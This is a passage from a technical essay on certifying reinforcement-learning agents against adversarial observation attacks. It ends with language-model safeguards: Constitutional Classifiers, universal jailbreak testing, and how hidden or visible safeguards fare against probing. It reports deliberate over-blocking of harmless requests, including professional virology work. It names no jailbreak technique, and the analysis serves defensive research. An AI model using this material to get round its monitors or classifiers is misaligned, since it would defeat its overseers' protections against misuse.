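$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\left[\Phi^{-1}(q_1)-\Phi^{-1}(q_2)\right]$$

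With $\sigma=0.1$, values of 0.8 and 0.6 give a certified radius of about 0.029. Values of 0.8 and 0.79 give less than 0.002.

Certifying individual actions guarantees the return of a whole run only if the certificate holds at every step. If it fails at even one step, the agent may end up in states that nobody checked, and the guarantee for the rest of the run is lost. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this requirement is wasteful in games like Pong, where many moves hardly matter. They certify the total reward instead and let individual actions change.

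### Policy smoothing

In policy smoothing, the agent adds fresh Gaussian noise to every observation before acting on it, in training and in use. An attacker's change to the observation only shifts the mean of the noisy input. If the change is small compared with the noise, the agent could easily have received the same input by chance, so an outcome that is nearly certain without an attack must still be likely under attack.

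Turning this into a proof is harder than in image classification, where the attacker alters a single image. During a run, the attacker can watch how the noise has affected the agent and save its budget for a critical moment. Kumar and colleagues proved that this flexibility does not weaken the guarantee. In the worst possible environment, the attacker can do no better than using its whole budget on one number in the first observation.

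Their theorem uses a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ that limits the total $\ell_2$ change over the whole run. If an outcome has a probability of at least $p$ without an attack, then under every attack within the budget its probability is at least

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

An outcome with a probability of 99%, for example, keeps a probability of at least 91% when $\varepsilon=\sigma$ and at least 63% when $\varepsilon=2\sigma$.

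To bound the expected return, designers apply the theorem to a series of thresholds $r_1<r_2<\dots<r_m$. They first estimate the probability $p_i$ that the return is at least $r_i$ when nobody attacks. If returns are never negative, the expected return under attack is at least

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}(r_i-r_{i-1})\ \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_i)-\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right),\qquad r_0=0$$

Suppose an agent earns at least 50 in 99% of its runs and at least 100 in 90% of them. Without an attack, its expected return is at least $50\times0.99+50\times0.90=94.5$. The certified return falls to about 87 for $\varepsilon=\sigma/2$, 76 for $\varepsilon=\sigma$ and 43 for $\varepsilon=2\sigma$.

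Kumar and colleagues estimated the probabilities from 10,000 runs per agent. With that many runs, the standard allowance for sampling error lowers each probability by about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The resulting certificate is statistical, but it requires no knowledge of the environment or the network, because the designers only have to run the agent and record its returns.

For a pole-balancing task (CartPole) and one round of Pong, the certified return of the smoothed agent was higher than the return an undefended agent earned under attack. Smoothed agents also earned much more under attack than their certified return. Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose for these tasks or the attack on the smoothed agents was weak.

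The method failed on a full game of Pong, which lasts until one player has scored 21 goals. The theorem assumes nothing about the environment, so its guarantee must hold even where a single early change ruins everything that follows. In Pong, an attack on one round barely affects the next. To lower the average score, an attacker needs a budget that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but the agent cannot tolerate correspondingly more noise in each image. A car that drives for hours probably resembles the full game more than a single round.

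With more noise, an agent can be certified against larger attacks, but its ordinary return falls. Wang and colleagues designed CAMP (2025) to improve this trade-off by training the network to widen the gap between its best and second-best actions. When they added a term for the gap to the usual training loss, the network overestimated its values, so they train a reference network in the usual way and train a second network to imitate its choices while widening the gaps.

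CAMP helped most in a version of CartPole where the agent sees the last five observations. With $\sigma=0.4$, it doubled the certified return for budgets between 0.2 and 1.0. It also clearly outperformed ordinary training with noise on a simulated motorway, but the improvements on three Atari games were smaller. In most tasks it roughly doubled the training time (from 7 to 14 hours on one GPU for the motorway).

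These budgets are small for images. On the Atari game Freeway, CAMP's advantage was most noticeable for total budgets between 38 and 102 brightness levels. Each frame has $84\times84=7{,}056$ pixels, so changing every pixel by one level uses $\sqrt{7{,}056}=84$ levels of the budget. Doing this to two frames would use 119 levels, more than the largest of these budgets.

### Certificates that penalise risk

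An expected return can conceal a small chance of disaster. Suppose one policy always earns 80, while another earns 100 in nine runs out of ten and −100 in the tenth. Both have an expected return of 80. Li and colleagues extended return certificates in September 2026 to an objective that separates them, the exponential utility

$$U_\beta=\frac1\beta\log\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta X}\right],\qquad \beta<0$$

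where $X$ is the return of a run. For small $\beta$, this is roughly the mean plus $\beta/2$ times the variance, so a negative $\beta$ penalises unpredictable returns. The steady policy scores 80 for every $\beta$. The risky one scores about 51 with $\beta=-0.01$ and −54 with $\beta=-0.05$.

Their method builds on *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Every attack changes the probability distribution over runs. The exact set of distributions an attacker can cause is too complicated to search, so the method searches a larger, convex set containing every distribution within a certain distance of the ordinary one. Finding the worst distribution in this set reduces to a convex problem with only two unknowns. The result is a valid lower bound because giving the attacker more options cannot improve the worst case.

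The derivation assumes that the attacker changes only the first observation. This is less restrictive than it sounds, at least for $\ell_2$ budgets, because the worst-case attacker in Kumar and colleagues' proof also changes only the first observation.

Li and colleagues also tested whether risk-averse training produces policies with better certificates. In Lunar Lander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, the certified bounds rose as $\beta$ in training decreased from −0.3 to −0.7, then fell at −0.8. Risk-averse policies generally had higher certified bounds than risk-neutral ones, even when the certificate did not account for risk, particularly for large attack budgets.

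They explain the pattern with a machine that wears out. A risk-averse operator repairs the machine at an earlier stage of wear, so a slightly false reading is less likely to change the decision. If the operator is too risk-averse, however, the machine spends too much time in repair, and the certified return falls. (Li and colleagues rescaled the rewards in each task, so their values of $\beta$ are not comparable with those in the example above.)

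### What a return bound implies about safety

The maximin objective is about return, so a certified return is a lower bound on exactly the quantity its supporters care about. It also gives some information about safety if the reward includes a penalty for violations. Suppose no run can earn more than $M$, and a run with a violation can earn at most $M-C$. If $P$ is the probability of a violation under attack, the expected return is at most $M-CP$. A certified expected return of $B$ therefore implies

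$$P\le\frac{M-B}{C}$$

With $M=100$ and $B=80$, the violation probability is at most 40% if $C=50$ and at most 1% if $C=2{,}000$.

This bound is calculated as if violations caused all the lost return, even if the agent was merely slow. In the earlier comparison of driving policies, Guarded never crashed under attack, but its worst-case return was zero because it stopped safely. If a crash lowers the maximum return from 100 to −200, a certified return of zero shows only that Guarded crashes in at most a third of attacked runs.

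A larger penalty reduces this problem. Suppose a policy crashes in 5% of runs under the worst attack and earns 80 before penalties. If each crash subtracts $C$, its expected return is $80-0.05C$, and the formula limits the violation probability to $5\%+20/C$. This is 45% for $C=50$ and 6% for $C=2{,}000$. The larger penalty does not make the policy safer, and it lowers the highest certifiable return from 77.5 to −20. But designers can certify a policy with a different reward function from the one they trained it on, so they can use a huge penalty for certification without making training harder.

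A certified exponential utility gives a tighter limit than a certified mean of the same size, because rare large losses lower it so much. Writing $k=-\beta$ and repeating the argument for a certified utility $U$ gives

$$P\le\frac{e^{k(M-U)}-1}{e^{kC}-1}$$

With $M=100$, $C=200$ and $k=0.02$, a certified utility of 80 limits the violation probability to 0.9%, while a certified mean of 80 limits it only to 10%. A policy's utility is never higher than its mean, so a given value is harder to certify for the utility than for the mean. But even a certified utility of 50 limits the violation probability to 3.2%.

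The simplest approach is to certify safety without reward. Kumar and colleagues used their theorem to bound returns, but it applies to any yes-or-no property of a run, including whether the agent stayed out of the unsafe set. Suppose designers run a smoothed agent 10,000 times without an attack and see no violation. They can be 95% confident that at least 99.97% of its runs without an attack are safe. If so, at least 99.2% are safe under an attack with $\varepsilon=\sigma$, and at least 92% under one with $\varepsilon=2\sigma$.

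The certified probability of avoiding a violation is always below 100%, so it could satisfy a constraint on the probability of a violation but never a hard safety constraint. Strict limits also need a great deal of testing. Certifying at most one violation in 10,000 attacked runs with $\varepsilon=\sigma$ would require about 2.5 million ordinary runs without a violation.

### Checking every sequence of actions

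A hard constraint requires a different kind of proof. Wu and colleagues, whose 2022 paper argued for separating ordinary reward from safety under attack, developed one for image-based agents. They divide the agent into a predictor, which estimates the true state from the image, and a controller, which picks an action from that estimate. They call the method partially supervised reinforcement learning because the predictor learns from the true states recorded during training, while the controller learns from reward.

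Their certification algorithm, TASC, starts from a known state and a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ for each image. It then works as follows:

1. Take the image that belongs to the current true state and compute bounds on what the predictor could output for any image within $\varepsilon$ of it.
2. Pass all estimates within those bounds through the controller to find every action the agent might take.
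3. For each of these actions, use the known dynamics to find the next true state.
4. Repeat from each new state until the end of the horizon, which produces a tree of possible action sequences.
5. If the tree contains no unsafe state, the policy is safe at this $\varepsilon$. Raise $\varepsilon$ and start again, stopping when an unsafe state appears.

The attack can distort the agent's estimate, but the tree always follows the true state. For the braking car with a budget of 2 levels, the estimate at 30 metres can be anything from 26 to 34, so the car may brake or continue, and the tree splits into two branches, both safe. On one, the car stops 15 metres short of the barrier. On the other, it reaches 20 metres, where the estimate is at most 24, so it has to brake.

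Just above 3.5 levels, an attacker can push the estimate at 20 metres past 27 and make the car continue, which creates the unsafe branch. The certified radius for safety is therefore 3.5 levels. A certificate that the car's actions stay unchanged fails at 1.5 levels, because the attacker can then make the car brake early, even though braking early is harmless.

*CROP* includes a related tree search that lists the ways an attack could change the agent's actions and finds the lowest return that any of them would produce. The same kind of tree can therefore be used to certify either return or safety, depending on what the designers search it for.

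TASC is sound, meaning it never certifies a budget at which the policy is unsafe, because its bounds contain every action an attacker could cause. The bounds may also contain actions that no attack could cause, in which case the certified radius is smaller than the true one. With exact bounds, TASC is also complete. Every branch then corresponds to a real attack, because the attacker has a separate budget for each image and can choose freely at every step. An unsafe state in the tree therefore proves that the policy is unsafe. The certified radius can still fall short of the true one by the increment used to raise $\varepsilon$.

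The size of the tree limits how far ahead TASC can search. An agent with five actions and 15 steps has about 30 billion possible action sequences. The search follows only those that an attacker might cause, which can be a tiny fraction of the total. If an attack leaves two actions possible at three of the steps and only one at the others, there are just eight sequences. But the tree grows quickly as $\varepsilon$ rises, and looser bounds also make it larger.

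### The driving experiments

Wu and colleagues tested the method in three simulated driving scenarios with horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps. They also trained agents against altered images, using two methods that rely on the division into predictor and controller. Combining that division with adversarial training improved certified safety while keeping ordinary reward high and the state estimates accurate. This suggests that the certified radius can be increased without losing much ordinary reward, at least in these tasks.

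The experiments trained agents on a reward that still included a crash penalty, and TASC measured safety afterwards, so the agents were not trained for the separated objective. Designers can still use such certificates to check several trained policies against a fixed safety requirement and choose the best one that meets it, but a better policy may exist that nobody trained.

The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The dynamics must be deterministic, so the model cannot include another driver who may or may not brake. The simulator must produce the right image for every state, and the certificate covers only runs from a known start. If a car makes five decisions per second, a horizon of 15 steps lasts three seconds, and the car could be about to crash at the end of it. Designers could deal with this by also requiring every branch to end in a state from which a backup controller,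 with a sensor the attacker cannot reach, can keep the car safe.

Policy smoothing needs none of these assumptions. It works in random environments that nobody has modelled, and Kumar and colleagues applied it to a task with up to 999 steps. However, it cannot rule out a violation completely. The two methods also assume different attackers, since the attacker's budget applies to each image in TASC and to the whole run in policy smoothing.

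### Safety certificates with fewer assumptions

More recent work has relaxed several of TASC's conditions. In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) address the requirements that the start be known and the images exact. They train a network to generate images from a state $s$ and a short list of extra numbers $z$, which represent features such as lighting and road texture. They prove that, from a given start, the vehicle stays in its lane at every step for every possible $z$.

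To cover other starts, they take a random sample of $N$ starting states and check each one. If the proof succeeds for $V$ of them, then with confidence $1-\delta$ the probability that a new random start is safe is at least

$$\frac{V}{N}-\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

Ma and colleagues used 2,000 starts. If the proof succeeded for all of them, the formula would give a probability of at least 97% at 95% confidence. An exact binomial calculation would give 99.85%, so the formula is quite conservative when nearly every start passes. The guarantee is probabilistic over where the vehicle starts but worst-case over what the camera shows.

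They also train the controller to be easier to certify. Training starts from a controller that already drives well. One loss term keeps the new controller close to it, and another penalises rapid growth in the set of states the vehicle might reach. The algorithm trains more often on starting states that are hard to certify and gradually lengthens the horizon. In a flight simulator, a driving simulator and a physical car at one-tenth scale, the trained controllers had considerably higher certified probabilities of safety than three existing methods, with broadly similar ordinary performance. The trade-off was image quality, as the generator produces greyscale images of only 8 by 16 pixels.

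Ma and colleagues addressed natural variation in camera images, not attacks. But their proof allows for error in the generated images by checking every image within a fixed distance of each one. If real images differ from generated ones by at most $\varepsilon_1$ and an attacker can add a change of up to $\varepsilon_2$ in the same norm, checking all images within $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ would cover both. The larger margin would make the proof harder and probably shorten the horizon for which it succeeds.

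*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) leaves out the extra numbers and generates a single image for each state. This avoids unrealistic variation in the generated images that would loosen the bounds, but it accounts for less variation in lighting. The paper tests the approach on a braking car and three standard control tasks.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) keeps the extra numbers and also allows disturbances to the dynamics, as long as they stay within a known set. The vehicle's next state no longer has to follow exactly from its current state and action. This brings the certificates closer to the corridor example, which had gusts of wind but let the agent see its true position.

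All three papers replace the camera with a learned model, so their guarantees for the real vehicle depend on how accurate that model is. Ma and colleagues' theorem requires every real image, in every state and condition, to be close to one that the generator can produce. Developers can check this only for the images they have collected. The generator for the physical car was fine-tuned on 400 labelled images, and if none of them showed low sun on a wet road, the proof does not cover those conditions.

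## Whether the choice depends on attacks being rare

A certificate for attacks of a given size is valid however often attacks occur. The argument for the separated objective is less secure, because Wu and colleagues base it partly on the claim that attacks are rare. One can use the driving policies Fast, Guarded and Crawl to calculate how rare attacks need to be.

### Break-even attack rates

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of trips comes under the worst attack and the rest are ordinary. If Fast's return under attack is $-C$, the expected returns per trip are

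$$\text{Fast: }100-(100+C)\,p\qquad\text{Guarded: }90-90p\qquad\text{Crawl: }40-10p$$

Guarded beats Fast when

$$p>\frac{10}{10+C}$$

This is about 4.8% for $C=200$, the value used in the earlier comparison and in the table, and 0.1% for $C=10{,}000$. Guarded beats Crawl as long as $p$ is below 62.5%, whatever the crash penalty.

| Share of trips attacked | Fast | Guarded | Crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
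| 0% | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| 1% | 97 | 89.1 | 39.9 |
| 10% | 70 | 81 | 39 |
| 70% | −110 | 27 | 33 |

This is Xu and Mannor's weighted sum with $w=1-p$, so an estimate of how often attacks happen would supply the weight.

The rarity of attacks is a good argument against the maximin objective, which selects Crawl, because Crawl has the highest expected return only if attackers interfere with most trips.

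But the same calculation also counts against Guarded. If one trip in a million comes under attack, Fast has the higher expected return unless the penalty for a crash is at least about 10 million points, the reward for 100,000 successful trips. Fast's advantage grows as attacks become rarer, so someone who rejects the maximin objective only because attacks are rare should reject the safety constraint too.

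The case for the constraint needs a further premise, and either of two could serve. One is that reward functions penalise some harms too lightly, as Knox and colleagues found for crashes. If 100 points stand for a profit of \$10, the break-even cost of a crash is \$1 million, and a crash that kills a passenger plausibly costs far more. With a realistic penalty, expected return already favours Guarded, and the constraint protects against setting the penalty wrong. The other premise is that nobody may accept certain kinds of harm in exchange for any amount of convenience.

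The two premises lead to different choices when attacks are extremely rare. At one attack in a trillion trips, the break-even cost is \$1 trillion. A designer who accepts only the first premise should therefore choose Fast, but one who accepts the second should still choose Guarded.

### When attackers choose the rate

So far $p$ has been fixed, but attackers can choose whether to attack based on the policy. Suppose an attacker loses 10 by attacking, but gains 50 from a crash or 5 from a stopped car. They will attack Fast on every trip they can reach and leave Guarded and Crawl alone. If they can reach 5% of trips, Fast averages 85 and Guarded earns its full 90. Guarded now beats Fast once attackers can reach 3.3% of trips, down from 4.8% when $p$ was fixed, because they no longer attack Guarded.

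This makes past attack rates a poor guide. A company that runs Guarded would record no attacks, might conclude that it could safely switch to Fast, and would then be attacked.

Deterrence can also favour Crawl. An attacker who wants disruption might value a stopped car at 15, which would make it worth attacking Guarded but still not Crawl. Crawl then does better if the attacker can reach more than 56% of trips. That is a very high share of a car company's trips over a year, but someone who jams a whole district could reach it for a month.

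Data on accidental faults can also mislead. Suppose a one-second camera fault causes a crash only if it falls in one particular second out of a thousand. A random fault then has a one in a thousand chance of causing a crash, but an attacker who waits for the right second will nearly always succeed. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) uses a similar patient attacker to criticise a common formula for terrorism risk, which multiplies the probability of an attack, its chance of success and the damage it would cause. The first two factors depend on how the attacker decides when to strike, which the formula leaves out.

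Game theorists have a standard model for this situation, the Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it and then responds. It suits a deployed policy, which attackers can often study at leisure. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014), in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, define a version in which a defender with limited guards protects several targets. The defender's expected payoff is

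$$U_d=\sum_i a_i\,\big[\,c_i\,U_d^c(i)+(1-c_i)\,U_d^u(i)\,\big]$$

where $c_i$ is the probability that a guard covers target $i$, $a_i$ is the probability that the attacker chooses it, and $U_d^c(i)$ and $U_d^u(i)$ are the defender's payoffs from an attack on it when it is covered and uncovered. The attacker's payoff has the same form with different values. The defender chooses the $c_i$ first, and the attacker then picks the most attractive target. Police at Los Angeles airport used a program based on such a game to place checkpoints and dog patrols, and the US Federal Air Marshals Service used another to assign marshals to flights.

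A small example shows how sharply the attack probability can depend on the defence. One guard protects two terminals. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker at the large terminal and 5 at the small one, and an attack on a guarded terminal is worth nothing. If the guard spends 60% of the time at the large terminal, attacking there is worth $10\times0.4=4$ and attacking the small one is worth $5\times0.6=3$, so the attacker picks the large one. If the guard spends 70% of the time there, the values are 3 and 3.5, and the attacker picks the small one. A ten-point change in the guard's schedule has moved the probability of an attack on the large terminal from 1 to 0. (Attackers in this model always attack something. The driving example adds the option of staying away.)

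If the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses, the defender's best commitment is the maximin strategy. The maximin objective therefore suits a defender facing an attacker who always attacks and wants only to lower the agent's reward. Real attackers often want something else. An attacker who wants crashes, for example, has no reason to spend money making Crawl 10 points slower. Korzhyk and colleagues cite work on terrorism in which attackers also care about propaganda and the cost of an attack, and they note that the games used in practice do not have exactly opposed payoffs.

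The model also assumes that attackers can observe the defence. This assumption matters little for the airport, because Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, under a condition on how guards can be assigned, the defender's best commitment is also a sound choice against attackers who cannot observe it. But they found that this result fails fairly often when an attacker can hit several targets at once. That is a concern for software, because someone who finds a flaw in a driving policy can use it against every car that runs the policy.

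Designers who can't predict the attack rate can work with a range instead. Brown and Cox recommend choosing the action with the highest minimum expected payoff over the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. This is also a maximin rule, so it weakens the argument from rarity. All three driving policies do worse as $p$ rises, so only the top of the range matters. With $C=200$, Guarded is best when the top is between 4.8% and 62.5%. The maximin objective is the special case where the top is 100%, which is reasonable only for designers who know almost nothing about how often attacks happen.

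In Brown and Cox's own example, an attacker has two plans, one with a 30% chance of success and one with a 60% chance. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether the second plan would work, and switches to the first if it would not, the obvious defence of protecting only against the second plan saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009), in *Nature plays with dice*, reached a similar result for the defence of several sites. They found that the defender should concentrate money on the sites where it does the most good when the threat is random, but spread it to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable site when the attacker is strategic.

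These results support worst-case planning for whatever harm an attacker might seek to cause. They don't show how much ordinary performance to give up for that protection, because the models include only the damage from attacks.

### Language models and frequent attacks

The assumption that attacks are rare is hardest to defend for publicly available language models, since anyone can type an attack with almost no effort. Attacks may still be a small share of requests, but if a service answers a billion requests a week and one in a million is a serious attempt at misuse, it faces 1,000 attempts a week. Attackers can also retry and share whatever works. Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which get past a model's safeguards on most of the dangerous questions in a field.

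Developers have nevertheless kept ordinary usefulness and safety apart. An early example is *Safe RLHF* (2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the practice of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It trains one model to score how helpful an answer is, $r$, and another to score how harmful it is, $c$. As *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the problem, the aim is

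$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[r]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[c]\le d$$

where both averages run over prompts and the model's answers. Training adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, using a running average of the harm scores to judge whether the constraint holds.

This looks like the separated objective, but the constraint limits average harm over a given mix of prompts. If a harmful answer scores 1, a harmless one scores 0 and the limit is $d=0.01$, a model that gives in to every attack still passes as long as attacks make up less than 1% of the prompts, so the constraint protects less when attacks are rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) says the original method gives no formal guarantee that the trained model meets its constraint, and adds a statistical one. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*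 (2026), a later method constrains the whole distribution of harm scores instead of the average. But a statistical guarantee only covers prompts like those in the sample, not the unusual ones that attackers write.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, added a separate filter. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models as classifiers to monitor a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Written rules define what is and isn't allowed. They treat resistance to universal jailbreaks and practical usability as separate requirements and measure each on its own.

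In automated tests, the model with classifiers refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers raised refusals of production traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. In the paper's other main result, testers found no universal jailbreak in more than 3,000 hours, but they were attacking an earlier prototype that refused far more requests. Together, the results therefore do not show that one system was both hard to break and convenient to use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a later public contest found one universal jailbreak.

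Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared four versions of the system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five test questions. Computing use is relative to the older classifiers.

| System | Computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
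| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap first check, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system uses much less computing, adding only about 1% to the computation needed to run the language model. The improvement in robustness is less certain. If the final system were no harder to break than the two before it, testers would still have found at most one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts about half the time. The final system also refuses slightly more traffic than those two. The table reports the three measures separately because a single combined score would have hidden these differences.

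These figures also allow a break-even calculation like the one for Guarded. Let an ordinary answer be worth 1 and a refusal nothing, and leave out computing costs. The first classifiers lost 0.0038 of an answer per request and, by Anthropic's figures, cut the success rate of attacks from 86% to 4.4%. If a fraction $p$ of requests are attacks, the classifiers are worthwhile when a successful attack does more harm than

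$$\frac{0.0038}{0.816\,p}$$

ordinary answers are worth. For one attack in a million requests, that is about 4,700 answers. With the final system's refusal rate and the same protection, it is about 600. Help with a chemical weapon is surely worse than 4,700 unanswered questions, so here expected value and a safety constraint recommend the same thing.

The trade-off has become steeper with Anthropic's more capable models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers deliberately set to block many requests that the company considers probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than for any earlier model. When researchers at Amazon reported a way past the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more routine programming requests. A blocked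 request usually goes to a less capable model, which is easier on the user than a refusal. Guarded would have a similar advantage if it drove on slowly when it detected an attack.

The same announcement gives an example of the attack rate influencing the choice of policy. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and was released by Anthropic only to a small group of trusted partners. Attacks should be rare among vetted users, so a developer can use a policy closer to Fast.

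For biology, Anthropic went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked, because misuse could be catastrophic. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules and retrained it to separate harmless questions from risky ones more accurately. Better classifiers can therefore recover some of the ordinary reward that a safety requirement takes away, but professional work in fields such as virology remained blocked, so researchers in those fields still lost nearly all of that reward.

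Attackers' ability to observe the defence also mattered here. Anthropic at first hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, which covered requests about developing advanced language models. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* (2026), its developer account said that visible safeguards have to be more robust because people can probe them, while hidden ones can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic made the hidden safeguards visible after users complained. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had "made the wrong tradeoff" and that users might see more false positives.

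Anthropic measures safety separately but doesn't treat it as a hard constraint. It considers full robustness to jailbreaks "probably impossible", so a rule that no attack may succeed would leave it with no model to release. Instead, it adjusts the safety margin to the severity of the possible harm. Its draft severity scale for jailbreaks grades harms in a similar way, and a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond what existing tools offer scores zero.

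### Catastrophes that must not happen even once

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) starts from a premise missing from the break-even calculation, that some events would be unacceptable even if they happened only once. It calls these events catastrophes. An agent acts over a series of episodes and earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each. During training, it can ask a judge whether a given sequence of observations and actions, real or invented, would be catastrophic. Once deployed, it can't ask the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure.

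Christiano scores an agent on two numbers, the probability of a catastrophe and the total reward if none occurs. He compares the agent with the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision, whatever the environment does. In 2023, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, from the research group FAR.AI, gave a practical reason to keep two such scores. Game-playing programs with superhuman average performance had proved highly vulnerable to adversaries, and worst-case robustness might continue to lag behind average performance.

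Applied to the driving policies, this formulation excludes Fast however rare attacks are, because some possible input makes it crash. It then ranks Guarded and Crawl by the reward they earn, including on attacked trips. Guarded ranks higher if fewer than 62.5% of trips are attacked, and Crawl ranks higher if more are. The attack rate therefore affects the choice between safe policies but not the safety requirement itself. This avoids a weakness of the separated objective, which would prefer Guarded even if every trip were attacked.

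The formulation assumes that some policy is never catastrophic in any environment. A commenter on the post objected that this is a strong assumption. If the judge looks only at outcomes, an environment could produce a disaster whatever the agent did. Christiano's definition partly deals with this by counting an episode as catastrophic only if the agent made a terrible decision and could reasonably be expected to handle the observations it received. Under this definition, a car crushed by a falling bridge has not failed. But someone then has to decide which observations the agent should be able to handle, much as designers have to choose a perturbation budget.

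One could train such an agent by searching every possible environment for a catastrophe before each episode, adding any catastrophe found to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeating the search until none remains. Christiano proves that this works for a competent learner, but the search takes exponentially long. A practical substitute is to train a second agent that plays the environment and tries to cause a catastrophe, though Christiano thought this could not work on its own. Daniel Ziegler described an attempt at this approach in AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* (2022). The project used descriptions of injuries in generated stories as a stand-in for catastrophes, and trained a classifier to filter them out even when the input was adversarial.

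A search of this kind can miss things. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* notes that there may be far too many possible inputs to search thoroughly. For example, participants in Anthropic's paid testing programme made 569,000 attempts against its two-stage classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, but experts outside the programme, using automated tools, found several.
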